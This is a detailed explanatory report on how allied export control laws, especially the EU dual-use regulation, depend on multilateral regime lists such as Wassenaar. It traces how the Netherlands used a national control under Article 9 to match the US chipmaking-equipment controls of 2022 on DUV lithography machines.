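# How allied export control laws depend on multilateral regime lists, and what that meant for matching US chip controls

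## How export control lists work and why allies took theirs from international regimes

Export controls are laws that let a government decide which goods, software and technology may leave the country, where they may go and who may receive them. They apply to weapons and to dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. An advanced chip, for example, can train a translation program or simulate a nuclear explosion. Since the mid-1990s the United States and its allies have controlled largely the same dual-use items because they draw up common lists in four informal groups of states called regimes. The most important regime for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and related dual-use items.

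On 7 October 2022 the United States, at first acting alone, restricted exports to China of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that no multilateral regime had listed. American firms dominate several kinds of chipmaking equipment, but not lithography, the step in which a machine prints the chip's pattern with light. Dutch and Japanese firms together held more than 99 per cent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The analysis also estimated that China would probably need decades to replace the lost American equipment by itself, but as little as a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help.

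The United States therefore needed the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to restrict the same items. But the allies' export control laws existed mainly to implement the regime lists, and the new US controls covered items that were not on those lists.

### Licences and the four kinds of control

An export licence is a government's permission to send an item to a given destination, user or use. Wolf, Kilcrease and Helder (2022), in *Areas and Priorities for US and EU Export Control Cooperation*, point out that a company applying for a licence is obeying the law, not asking for a waiver from it. The government grants the application if the export fits its policy. Officials may consider the destination country, the security of its region, the sensitivity of the item, the buyer's credentials and the stated use, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat's *Wassenaar Arrangement on Export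 Controls for Conventional Arms*. A licence requirement is not a ban, but it comes close to one when officials apply a "presumption of denial", meaning they start from refusal.

Governments use four kinds of control:

- A list-based control is a duty to get a licence before exporting an item described on a published list. The October 2022 rules added an entry for 11 types of advanced chipmaking machine, so a US firm now needs a licence to sell one to China.
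- A catch-all control, also called an end-use control, applies to unlisted items and depends on what the buyer intends to do with them. Under the October 2022 rules a general-purpose etching machine needed a licence if it was going to a Chinese plant that made 14-nanometre logic chips, but not if the plant made older 28-nanometre chips.
- An end-user control depends on who receives the item. A US supplier needs a licence to sell even an ordinary chip to Huawei, the Chinese technology company.
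- A services control applies to help given by people or firms, even where the equipment itself is free of controls. An American engineer needs a licence to service a foreign-made machine in a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips.

Most export control systems are based on lists. Each entry describes an item by its technical parameters, so small differences in wording determine what is covered. According to CSIS, the Wassenaar entry for lithography machines covers those whose light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or which can print features of 45 nanometres or less. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the newest generation, meet that description. The best machines of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) generation use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they are not covered by the wavelength criterion. They are not covered by the feature-size criterion either, because the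 formula governments must use for it does not account for multiple patterning, in which a chipmaker exposes the same layer several times to print finer lines.

An exporter can compare a machine with an entry like this to work out whether the machine needs a licence. The drawback of such precision, as Evans (2014) describes in *Revising export control lists*, is that someone must keep rewriting the entries as technology changes.

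### From COCOM to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The common lists date from the Cold War. Around 1950 the United States and a group of Western allies set up a committee in Paris, known as COCOM, to restrict exports to the communist bloc. Japan joined in 1952 and West Germany in 1955. COCOM kept an atomic list, a munitions list and an industrial list, and today's dual-use lists developed from the industrial list. The committee also reviewed individual sales. Evans explains that if a French company wanted to sell a listed computer to China, France needed COCOM's approval as well as its own licensing decision.

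COCOM made its decisions unanimously. According to *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023), this caused little trouble in the early years because the allies depended on American aid and the lists mostly followed American interests. By the 1980s, Europe and Japan had leading manufacturers of their own and wanted shorter lists. They suspected Washington of defining items so that the controls restricted European and Japanese companies but not their American competitors.

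From the start, the United States alone controlled many items that were not on the common lists, especially those in which it held a virtual monopoly (Aoi 2016, *Historical Background of Export Control Development in Selected Countries and Regions*). The United States and its allies disagreed early on over China. In 1952 the allies joined the United States in a separate committee that applied tighter controls to China than to the Soviet Union, a gap known as the "China differential". The allies gave up the differential in 1957, but the United States kept its own embargo on China into the 1970s.

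COCOM lost its purpose when the Soviet Union collapsed. Many members were glad to end American influence over their exports, Evans writes, but they still wanted common lists. The 17 members dissolved the committee on 31 March 1994 and agreed to keep using its lists in their national systems until a successor was in place. The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it and began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia and South Korea. It now has 42, according to its *About Us* page.

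Three other regimes deal with weapons of mass destruction. The founding years and membership figures below come from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

| Regime | Founded | What it covers | Participants, end of 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | Nuclear and nuclear-related materials, software and technology | 48 |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Items that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons | 43 |
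| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles and other unmanned craft that can deliver weapons of mass destruction | 35 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use items | 42 |

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a much looser body than COCOM. Its founding document, *Initial Elements* (1996), leaves every licensing decision to the individual state. If one member refuses a sale, another may still approve it and need only inform the rest. The document also provides that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states".

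The Wassenaar Arrangement Secretariat describes the regime's decisions as "politically binding", which means that members promise one another to control the listed items but are not legally bound to do so. An exporter has no legal duty until national or EU law creates one.

Under the promise, Evans notes, governments may add items to their own lists but may not drop the agreed ones. It is less clear whether a member may single out one country. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, read the Wassenaar sentence about not targeting any state as prohibiting such controls. That sentence does rule out a Wassenaar list aimed at China. But the same document leaves measures to "national legislation and policies", so it is hard to read it as barring a member from acting alone under its own law. The obstacles for allies were mostly their own domestic laws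 and habits.

### From a proposal to national law

Only a member state can propose a change to the Wassenaar list, though the idea may come from a licensing officer, a defence ministry or a company whose foreign rivals can sell freely. Each proposal has thirteen parts, including the current text, the new text and a technical justification. To qualify, an item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members also consider whether buyers can get the item from non-members, whether governments can control it in practice, whether it can be described clearly and whether another regime already covers it.

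Evans sets out the yearly calendar as it stood in 2014:

1. In early March the state uploads its proposal to a secure system, and the other members form a position on it.
2. In June technical experts meet for two weeks. They deal with about 60 proposals in an average year, send the difficult ones to working groups and take a poll of where each state stands.
3. Over the summer the states negotiate over the wording and the numerical thresholds.
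4. In the autumn the experts meet again. If they agree, the text goes to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, which usually takes place in December. If they do not, the proposal may return the following year, and an unwritten rule limits it to three years on the table.
5. After the plenary, each member puts the change into its own law.

Every member must agree to a change, so any one state can block it. Russia has made clear that it will block changes since Western governments sanctioned it over Ukraine.

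The last step is immediate in countries that apply the Wassenaar text directly, but it can take almost a year in countries that must translate the text or fit it into a different list. The December 2022 plenary agreed on new controls, including some on supersonic flight technology, and the United States added that year's decisions to its rules ten months later, on 18 October 2023, according to Visual Compliance's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). The EU has a similar delay. Its list update for 2019 included changes that two of the regimes had made during 2018, according to the *Summary of Proposals to Amend Council Regulation (EU) No. 428/2009 for 2019*.

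The whole process therefore takes at least a year. Allen and Goldston say it can take up to three years, even in favourable conditions. According to Evans, a government can add an item to its own national list in days.

Delays of this length are a particular problem for computing. In the 1990s Wassenaar controlled computers above a set performance level, and a new level took about two years to go from proposal to national law. The performance of an ordinary computer was likely to double in that time. Members therefore had to guess how fast machines would be two years later. If they guessed wrong, the control either caught ordinary commercial products or was already out of date.

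### Why allies relied on the regime lists

By the start of 2022, allied export controls on semiconductors almost entirely matched the Wassenaar list. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2022), the trade body of US chip companies, reviewed nine foreign partners, including Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. It found that all their controls on semiconductor items fell within the list, apart from some South Korean and Taiwanese limits on technology transfers linked to investment abroad. Exporters needed a licence for items on a regime list, but almost never for other items unless the government suspected a link to weapons of mass destruction. Governments refused only a small fraction of licence applications, even for exports to China.

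One reason is that, after the Cold War, allied governments treated dual-use controls as a way to stop the spread of weapons. The EU and Wassenaar definitions of a dual-use item both require some connection to military use, and an item is listed for its technical properties, regardless of the buyer. The controls were not meant to slow the growth of another country's chip industry. Wolf and colleagues found that EU states had, with very limited exceptions, no tradition, political culture or legal authority for controlling commercial items on other grounds.

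Common lists also made refusals easier to defend. A government that blocks a sale under a rule shared by some 40 states need not present the decision as its own judgement of the customer. Evans counts the legitimacy of sensitive trade among the purposes of export controls, along with political cover for companies if a buyer misuses a licensed item. The consensus rule also protected allies against Washington, because no item could enter the common list without their consent. This mattered to them after the quarrels of the 1980s.

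Competition between exporters was another reason to share a list. If only one country controls a machine, its manufacturers lose sales to foreign rivals. Evans observes that this matters far more for Wassenaar than for the other regimes, because countries export most weapons-of-mass-destruction technology in small quantities, while conventional dual-use entries can cover a large part of a country's trade. The Semiconductor Industry Association reported that Japanese officials had told public audiences before 2022 that they did not believe unilateral controls worked. Wassenaar only partly equalised terms between exporters. Members shared a list, but each decided for itself whether to grant a licence, so competitors in different countries could get different answers for the same customer.

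Small licensing staffs are probably another reason allies relied on regime lists, although the evidence for this is more indirect. Writing a list entry takes engineers who know the product, officials who know its military use, and people who know something about what foreign firms can supply. At Wassenaar, members share this work, which often fills six weeks of meetings a year. A government that wants its own entry has to do the work itself and then train licensing and customs officers to apply it. Allen and Goldston treat the capacity to enforce controls as separate from the legal power to adopt them, and think allied controls need both to work.

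### What US law allows

The United States implements the same regime lists, but its law also allows controls beyond them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs dual-use controls, power over almost any commodity, software, technology, user or use. The Act replaced a 1979 statute that had lapsed, leaving presidents to maintain the controls under emergency powers. The Act's stated purposes include limiting the military potential of other countries, preserving US military superiority and protecting human rights. Since 2013, the bureau has acknowledged in its regulations that it also controls some "purely civilian items", which the EU and Wassenaar definitions of dual-use leave out.

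Congress wrote into the Act that multilateral controls work best and that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective, so it did not intend to give the government a general licence to act alone. But Congress also ordered the government to identify and control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and missing from the regime lists. Wolf and colleagues conclude from the congressional hearings that a primary aim was to deal with China.

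The bureau can add entries to the US list, the Commerce Control List, without waiting for any regime to agree. The list contains the items that regime members have agreed to control and many others that only the United States controls.

It can also apply a control to a whole country. For years the United States blocked chip sales to customers with declared ties to the Chinese military but allowed sales of the same chips to commercial buyers in China. According to Allen and Goldston, shell companies helped the military get the chips anyway. A rule covering all of China removes the need to tell one Chinese buyer from another.

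The Entity List names particular companies and institutions. Once the bureau adds a party to the list, any item subject to US export rules, which Wolf and colleagues say includes "even a toothbrush", needs a licence if that party is involved in the transaction.

The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to items made abroad with US technology, software or components. For example, if a factory in Taiwan makes a chip with American machines, the bureau can require a US licence before the chip goes to a certain buyer or country, even though the chip has never been in the United States. In August 2020 the bureau used a version of this rule to cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips.

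Finally, the bureau can restrict what "US persons", meaning American individuals and companies, do for others, even when no American product is involved. Before October 2022 these restrictions covered support for weapons of mass destruction and foreign military intelligence. The bureau then took the position that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to support for weapons of mass destruction, and so required a licence for such help.

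### The October 2022 controls and the January 2023 understanding

The October 2022 rules combined most of these powers. They stopped sales of high-end AI chips to any buyer in China, and they restricted equipment, parts and American help for Chinese plants that made chips beyond set thresholds: logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, short-term memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below, and long-term memory (NAND) with 128 layers or more. Licence applications for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, while those for plants in China owned by companies from trusted countries were reviewed case by case. Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers soon received one-year authorisations to keep buying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified the rules by citing China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction,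 and human rights abuses. The emphasis on nuclear weapons and missiles may also have been meant for foreign governments. CSIS argued that it reminded the Dutch government that EU law already let member states control unlisted items that could be used for such weapons.

In late January 2023 the United States reached an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands. Officials preferred to call it an "understanding" because some details were still open. The three governments kept its terms secret, probably to reduce the risk of Chinese retaliation, so what outsiders knew at the time came largely from CSIS. People with knowledge of the talks confirmed to CSIS that Japan and the Netherlands would restrict exports of advanced lithography machines to China and would stop their companies from supplying substitutes for equipment that American firms could no longer sell there. CSIS inferred the technical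 threshold from the design of the US rules and concluded that it most likely covered both EUV machines and the best DUV machines. The Netherlands had already stopped licensing EUV exports to China in 2019, which it could do because EUV machines were on the Wassenaar list. The DUV machines were not on the list, so the Dutch government had to find authority in EU or Dutch law to control them.

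## The EU regulation and its exception for national controls

The Dutch government issues its own export licences, but it may not decide alone which items need one. Trade with countries outside the EU falls under the common commercial policy, which the member states transferred to the EU by treaty, so they may restrict exports only where EU law permits it. For chipmaking equipment, the relevant provision was Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which allows a member state to control items that are not on the common EU list for reasons of public security or human rights.

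### Why a member state needs EU permission

Governments tend to treat export controls as security policy, which the EU leaves largely to its members. In 1995 the European Court of Justice ruled that the controls are trade policy as well.

In 1991 the German company Fritz Werner applied for a licence to export to Libya a vacuum furnace for melting and casting metal. That September Germany added such furnaces to its control list, but only for exports to Libya, because officials feared that Libya would use them in its missile programme. They refused the licence. Werner sued, and a court in Frankfurt asked the European Court of Justice whether the common commercial policy allowed Germany to impose such a control.

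In *Fritz Werner Industrie-Ausrüstungen GmbH v Federal Republic of Germany* (1995), the Court held that a measure restricting exports is part of commercial policy even when its purpose is security. Otherwise any government could exempt a measure from the common policy by citing its own foreign policy needs, and differences between national rules would disturb trade inside the Community (the EU's trade arm at the time). National export restrictions are therefore lawful only if the Community has specifically authorised them. The Court had taken a wide view of commercial policy since the 1970s because, according to *The Reform of Common Rules on Exports of Dual-Use Goods* (2000), it reasoned that a policy confined to the traditional aspects of trade would become meaningless over time.

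Germany still had a good chance of winning, because the Community had authorised some national export restrictions. A 1969 regulation made exports free in principle but let member states restrict them on several grounds, including public security. The German government argued that the regulation covered only quotas, not licences. The Court disagreed, since a licence requirement can end in a ban. But it read "public security" broadly, to include a state's external as well as its internal security, and said that a serious disturbance to the state's foreign relations may affect that security. The Court left it to the judges in Frankfurt to apply this test to the furnace.

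The Court confirmed on the same day that exports of dual-use goods fall under the common commercial policy, in the criminal case against Peter Leifer and others (1995), which a court in Darmstadt had referred to it.

After the *Werner* ruling, states could no longer act without authorisation, but the Court interpreted the existing authorisation generously. It did not object in principle to a list entry that Germany had written itself and aimed at a single country. This matters for the later dispute over chips because the EU's dual-use regulations have used the term "public security" since 2000 without defining it more narrowly. A control whose real purpose was to protect a domestic industry from competition would be much harder to defend.

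### How the common list became tied to the regimes

The Community had adopted its first common dual-use rules in December 1994, ten months before the two judgments. It wanted to let goods move freely between member states, but several states still checked sensitive goods at their internal borders. If they dropped those checks, an exporter could send a machine through whichever country had the weakest export controls. The governments therefore agreed to remove most internal controls, provided they all applied common standards to exports from the Community.

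However, the member states kept the list of controlled goods out of Community trade law. *Council Regulation (EC) No 3381/94* (1994) set out the licensing procedure, while a separate foreign-policy decision contained the list. The regulation's preamble describes the list's contents as "of a strategic nature" and so a matter for the member states. To change an entry, governments had to adopt another foreign-policy decision. They had amended the original decision four times before the Council of the European Union (1996), made up of the member states' ministers, replaced the list in October 1996.

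The 1994 regulation was only loosely tied to the regimes. Its preamble refers to the states' international commitments, especially on non-proliferation, but the regulation did not limit the list to items that a regime had agreed to control. Article 5 also let a government control any unlisted dual-use item in order to pursue the regulation's aims effectively.

After *Werner* it was hard to justify keeping the list in a foreign-policy decision. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1334/2000* (2000) moved it into Annex I of the regulation. It also introduced two limits that still apply. Updates to the list had to conform to member states' commitments under the regimes or treaties, and a state could control unlisted items only for reasons of public security or human rights. The list was now Community law, but governments still chose the items because they negotiated the regime lists.

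*Council Regulation (EC) No 428/2009* (2009) kept both limits and extended the rules to brokers who arrange sales between other countries and to goods passing through the EU. By then the main complaint was delay, because each update to Annex I had to go through the EU's legislative process even though the regimes had already agreed on its contents. According to King's College London's *EU control list of dual-use items has been comprehensively updated* (2015), the update that took effect on 31 December 2014 contained about 400 changes that the regimes had agreed on in 2011, 2012 and 2013. Until then, European exporters had worked for up to three years with a list that no longer matched the international one.

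*Regulation (EU) No 599/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) dealt with this by letting the European Commission, the EU's executive, update Annex I through a delegated act, which the Commission adopts by itself and which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects within two months. The preamble justifies this faster procedure on the grounds that the changes are technical and must follow decisions already taken in the regimes. In other words, the legislators gave the Commission this power because it could only copy new regime entries, not add its own.

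### The list and the rule for updating it

The European Union's current export control law is *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which applies in every member state without national implementing laws. Annex I lists the controlled items in ten categories, from nuclear materials to aerospace, with chips and chipmaking equipment under electronics. According to its opening note, the list implements internationally agreed controls, including those of the four regimes and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

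Exporting any item in Annex I outside the EU requires a licence. The regulation grants a general authorisation for some items and low-risk destinations, so exporters do not have to apply for each sale. But Annex I does not single out countries of concern, so an entry cannot apply to China alone.

Under Article 17, the Commission may amend the list by delegated act, but only "in conformity with the relevant obligations and commitments" that the member states, or the EU itself, have accepted in the regimes or by treaty. It must first consult experts from each member state. The conformity requirement is the main legal reason the EU list depends on the regimes. If Wassenaar's members do not agree on a new entry, the Commission has no obvious basis for adding one, although in 2025 it tested how broadly the wording could be read.

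Article 17 binds only the Commission. If the Commission proposed it, the Parliament and the Council could amend the regulation itself at any time to list whatever they thought necessary, and no treaty prevented them from doing so. The Commission made such a proposal in 2016, and the member states' reaction is the best evidence of how attached they were to the regime lists.

### Controls on items outside the list

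Four articles allow authorities to require a licence for items that are not in Annex I.

| Article | Unlisted items covered | What triggers the licence duty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any dual-use item | Possible use in weapons of mass destruction, military use in a country under an arms embargo, or use as parts for military goods exported illegally |
| 5 | Cyber-surveillance items | Possible use in internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law |
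| 9 | Any dual-use item that a member state selects | A national measure taken for public security or human rights |
| 10 | Items on another member state's published list | Official notice that the item may have a use of concern for public security or human rights |

Article 4, the general catch-all control, takes effect when the national authority informs an exporter that an item is or may be intended for one of the uses in the table. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may also require a licence whenever the exporter has grounds to suspect such a use.

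A possible use is enough, but the authority still has to connect the item with one of those uses, which is difficult for chipmaking equipment. The definition of military use includes equipment for producing military goods, so it could in principle cover a machine in a plant that makes chips for weapons. But it applies only to countries under an arms embargo, and the regulation counts only embargoes that the Council, the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe or the UN Security Council has formally imposed. The EU's embargo on China rests on a political declaration that European leaders made in 1989, so it is doubtful whether it qualifies.

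The remaining ground is weapons of mass destruction, which CSIS thought Washington was pointing out to the Dutch government in October 2022. It might justify stopping a sale to a particular Chinese plant, but it is a poor basis for a rule covering every sale of a machine to China, because most buyers make chips for phones, cars and computers.

Article 5, new in 2021, covers only items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people through their data, so it cannot be used to control chipmaking equipment. It does let member states act together beyond the regimes. If every member state reports that a certain kind of transaction should need a licence, the Commission publishes the items and, where appropriate, the destinations, but any one state can block this by withholding its agreement. The member states must consider asking the regimes to add the published items to their lists.

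Article 9 is by far the most useful to a government that wants to match a US control. A member state may require a licence for an unlisted dual-use item or ban its export altogether. It needs no approval from the Commission or the other members, but it must notify them without delay, give its precise reasons and, if it draws up a national control list, describe the items on it. The Commission then publishes the measure. Under Article 3, such a control may apply to "all or certain destinations", so a state may limit it to particular countries, as Germany did with Libya. According to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026), national lists apply to all destinations outside the EU unless an entry states otherwise.

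Governments had held this power for more than two decades when the United States adopted its chip controls. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to control DUV lithography machines. The legal step was therefore small, requiring only a national measure with a public-security reason, followed by a notification. The political and technical steps were not necessarily small, because the government still had to write the entry, justify it and answer for it on its own.

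Article 9 has a narrower reach than US law. The regulation controls exports from EU territory, so a member state cannot use it to control a machine built elsewhere with European parts, the way the United States controls foreign-built machines under its foreign direct product rule. The 2009 regulation excluded services that involved people crossing borders. The 2021 regulation covers technical assistance, including repair and maintenance, because the Lisbon Treaty had made clear that cross-border assistance falls under EU powers. But the EU-wide rule applies only to help with Annex I items, and only where the provider knows of a possible use covered by Article 4 or has been informed of one by the authority. A member state may extend the rule to unlisted items, but it must do so separately, because adding a machine to its national list does not automatically require engineers to get a licence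 before servicing it.

### How one state's list affects the others

A national export control is easy to evade because goods move freely within the EU. If the Netherlands lists a machine and a neighbouring EU country does not, a dealer could move the machine there and export it.

One of the regulation's two partial remedies is Article 11, which lets a state require a licence for a transfer to another member state if the exporter or the authority knows that the item will leave the EU, its export would need a licence, and nobody will process it on the way. This helps the country that adopted the control but does not restrict a competitor in another member state that makes a similar product.

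Article 10 allows controls on a competitor in another member state. Once the Commission has published one state's national list, authorities in other member states can require a licence for the items on it without writing their own list. Sidley's *Global Arbitration, Trade and Advocacy Update* (2021) describes this change as making national controls "transmissible".

Each of the other member states decides whether to apply the control to its own exporters. If the Netherlands lists a type of deposition machine and a German company makes one too, the German company can go on exporting until the German authority informs it that the machine may have a use of concern. Germany may therefore apply the Dutch control case by case or not at all. If the German authority refuses a licence on this basis, it must tell the Commission and the other member states.

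Article 10 also depends on the Commission publishing a compilation of national control lists. The regulation took effect in September 2021, but the Commission did not publish the first compilation until 20 October 2023 (University of Liège, 2023). Until then, including the whole time the Netherlands was negotiating and adopting its first chip controls, other member states could not use Article 10. By the time the Commission published a newer compilation in July 2026, several states had their own lists and had begun to use one another's.

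### Who grants licences and enforces the rules

The member states share one control list, but they run the licensing system themselves. An exporter applies to the authority of the country where it is established, and the licence is valid throughout the EU. An individual licence covers one exporter and one foreign customer, usually for up to two years. When deciding on an application, the authority must consider its country's regime commitments, any sanctions, national foreign and security policy, and the risk that the item will be diverted to another use.

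This gives governments considerable freedom over items already on the list. The Dutch refusal to license EUV machines for China, for example, needed no change in EU law.

Other member states can influence a licensing decision but can rarely veto it. If one country has refused a licence in the past few years, another must consult it before approving an essentially identical sale, but may still approve the sale if it explains why. A government that believes a sale being licensed by another member state would harm its essential security interests may ask that state to refuse. The two then hold non-binding talks for up to ten working days. An objection is binding only in special cases, chiefly when the goods are located in the objecting country.

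Enforcement is national too. Each state's customs officers check shipments, and each state sets its own penalties, which the regulation requires to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Commission chairs a coordination group in which the states exchange information, but it does not issue licences, inspect companies or fine them. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) records that the Commission considered an EU licensing agency when it reviewed the rules in 2015, but dropped the idea because of the cost and a lack of support.

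The Commission could not add DUV machines to Annex I without a regime decision, and it could not refuse a licence to export one, so Washington had to deal with national governments.

### The 2016 proposal for an independent EU list

The Commission's attempt to make part of the EU's control list independent of the regimes was a response to concerns about surveillance technology, not chips. After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners reported that European companies had sold such technology to governments that used it against dissidents. The Wassenaar Arrangement added some of these products to its list, including software for breaking into computers and equipment for monitoring internet traffic, and the EU copied the entries, but other products remained uncontrolled.

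In September 2016, the Commission proposed to divide Annex I in two. Section A would continue to follow the regimes. Section B would be an "EU autonomous list", to which the EU could add items that no regime had agreed on. This list would start with two products that Germany had controlled on its own since 2015: monitoring centres, which authorities use to collect intercepted communications, and systems for storing communications data. The Commission also wanted a new catch-all control for items that a buyer might use for terrorism or serious human rights violations.

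The independent list could have grown well beyond surveillance. The Commission would have been able to amend Section B by delegated act. According to the preamble, it would weigh risks to human rights and to "the essential security interests of the Union and its Member States", and surveillance technology was only one example of what the section might cover. If the proposal had become law, the Commission could have argued in 2022 that advanced chipmaking equipment belonged in Section B, though either the Parliament or the Council could have blocked the addition.

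The main weakness of the plan, as the Commission acknowledged, was that other countries with surveillance companies might not adopt similar controls, and European companies could then lose sales to foreign rivals. The Commission expected the damage to be small because the controls would affect very little trade.

The Parliament supported the independent list, and in January 2018 it adopted 98 amendments, some of which gave the Commission more freedom to add and remove items. According to SIPRI, eleven member states gave the list qualified support in a working paper that month, but nine rejected it in another paper in May. WorldECR's *EU Member States push back on human rights-related tech export controls* (2018) identifies the nine as Sweden, the Czech Republic, Cyprus, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom.

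The nine governments warned that the plan would make Europe look like "a technology-averse continent" and an unlikely home for leading technology companies. They did not argue that the EU lacked the power to adopt it. They wanted the EU to coordinate with other large economies such as the United States, because they argued that unilateral controls would only move the trade elsewhere. DIGITALEUROPE (2018), a technology trade association, agreed, insisting that the regimes remain the baseline for the EU list and that any new rules be international.

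Human rights groups saw this as less principled. Amnesty International's *Leak reveals states are ready to put human rights defenders at risk* (2018) drew on internal German and Council documents and described a group of states, led by Sweden and Finland, that had first defeated the catch-all control and was now attacking the list. The two accounts are compatible, because a government can believe that unilateral controls do not work and also want to protect its exporters, and the regime lists served both purposes.

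Nine states were enough to stop the plan because the Council decides on trade legislation by qualified majority, and at least four states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population can block a proposal. The nine had almost 39 per cent. In June 2019 the Council adopted a negotiating position that removed every reference to an independent list. SIPRI traced the quarrel to a disagreement over whether the EU should use the regulation to set higher standards than other countries or simply to write into law what the regimes had agreed.

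Negotiations with the Parliament began that October. The issue was still unresolved in 2020, when Finland made its support for a compromise conditional on a full settlement of the independent list and the human rights catch-all, according to comments recorded in a Council of the European Union working paper. Negotiators reached a deal on 9 November 2020, according to European Sources Online, and the regulation took effect ten months later.

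The final regulation omits the independent list. Instead, the Parliament obtained the catch-all control on surveillance items in Article 5 and the procedure for publishing items if all the states agree. Article 9 now explicitly mentions terrorism, and Article 10 allows states to use one another's lists. The preamble also describes a mechanism for states to coordinate their response to new risks from emerging technologies. Under the preamble, states should follow this coordination with efforts to introduce equivalent multilateral controls.

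A year and a half before the American chip controls, the EU had considered creating a legal way to bypass the regimes and decided against it. Its dependence on their lists was by then partly a recent political decision as well as an inheritance from the 1990s. The Commission reopened the question of common controls in a 2024 White Paper.

### Sanctions against Russia and the cost of unanimity

The EU can ban exports of unlisted items from all its members at once by imposing sanctions. Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the Council to restrict trade with a country after the member states have adopted a foreign-policy decision to that effect. In a joint statement attached to the 2014 amendment, the Parliament, the Council and the Commission named sanctions and national measures as the ways to handle urgent cases involving surveillance technology. In 2019,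 SIPRI suggested using sanctions more, and noted that the EU had used them to restrict sales of surveillance technology to Iran, Myanmar, Syria and Venezuela.

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU used sanctions to stop exports to Russia of dual-use items and a long list of other advanced goods, including many chips. The dual-use regulation was badly suited to the task. Russia could veto any new Wassenaar entry, so the Commission could not have used Article 17 to add items to Annex I, and any addition would have applied to exports to every country, not just Russia. Under Article 9, each of the 27 governments would have had to adopt its own measure, and exporters could have looked for the country that was slowest to act.

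A sanctions regulation avoids all of these problems. It names the country, binds every member state from the same day and may cover goods with no listed military use. It can also single out companies and organisations, much as the US Entity List does. The Council of the European Union followed this procedure again in February 2025, when it tightened its sanctions on Belarus. It adopted a foreign-policy decision that strengthened the export ban for named organisations, then a regulation that gave effect to the decision. The ban covers the items in Annex I and a further list of goods that might help to improve the technology of the Belarusian defence and security sector.

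Sanctions let the EU act beyond the regimes quickly, but only if every member state agrees. One government can refuse, delay the decision or demand an exemption for its own industry. It can do so again at each renewal, and the EU's economic sanctions on Russia expire unless all the members extend them every six months. The EU can also act beyond the regimes through trade legislation, which needs only a qualified majority but is slow. The 2016 proposal took almost five years to become law.

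EU member states agreed on sanctions against Russia within days because a war had begun on the EU's border. They had no comparable agreement on China in 2022. Sanctions would also have required the EU to name China as the target, while the Dutch and Japanese governments were keeping even the terms of their understanding with Washington secret. The remaining option was Article 9, which the Netherlands could use without other member states' consent.

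## The Dutch orders on chipmaking machines

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines and the leading maker of DUV machines. EUV machines were already on the common EU list, so the Dutch government could block a sale to China by withholding the licence, and it has allowed no exports of them there since 2019. ASML's DUV machines were not on the list, so the government had to add its own national entries to control them. It did this for the newest models in 2023 and for somewhat older ones in 2024.

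### One list entry and two kinds of machine

Entry 3B001.f in Annex I covers lithography machines that use a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres or have a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nanometres or less, according to the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022). Wassenaar's entry has the same two criteria. Spain's official gazette, the BOE, printed the same Annex I entry in 2020. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the entry covers them.

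DUV machines with a wavelength of exactly 193 nanometres can fall under it only through the feature size, which exporters must calculate with a set formula:

feature size = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how much light the lens can collect. In an immersion machine, a film of water between the lens and the silicon wafer raises it to as much as 1.35. K reflects the quality of the rest of the printing process, and a lower K means finer lines. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit, but the EU entry, as reproduced on the website Eurlexa, fixes K at 0.35. The formula therefore gives 0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35, or about 50 nanometres, for the best immersion machines. They were unlisted because this is above 45 nanometres.

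The Dutch order of 2023 uses the same formula and threshold but sets K at 0.25. This lowers the result for the same machine to about 36 nanometres, so the machine needs a licence. DUV machines that work without water still do not need one, because their numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 and the formula therefore gives at least 48 nanometres.

The order then separates newer immersion machines from older ones by their "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a machine can align a new pattern with one it has already printed on the wafer. Multiple patterning depends on this accuracy, because each exposure must line up with the last.

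| | EUV | Newer immersion DUV | Older immersion DUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wavelength of the light | 13.5 nm | 193 nm | 193 nm |
| Smallest feature, K = 0.35 (EU entry) | about 14 nm | about 50 nm | about 50 nm |
| Smallest feature, K = 0.25 (Dutch entry) | about 10 nm | about 36 nm | about 36 nm |
| Overlay in the Dutch entry | not relevant | 1.50 nm or less | above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm |
| Dutch licence duty | already in force by 2018 | from 1 September 2023 | from 7 September 2024 |

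### The EUV licence that lapsed in 2019

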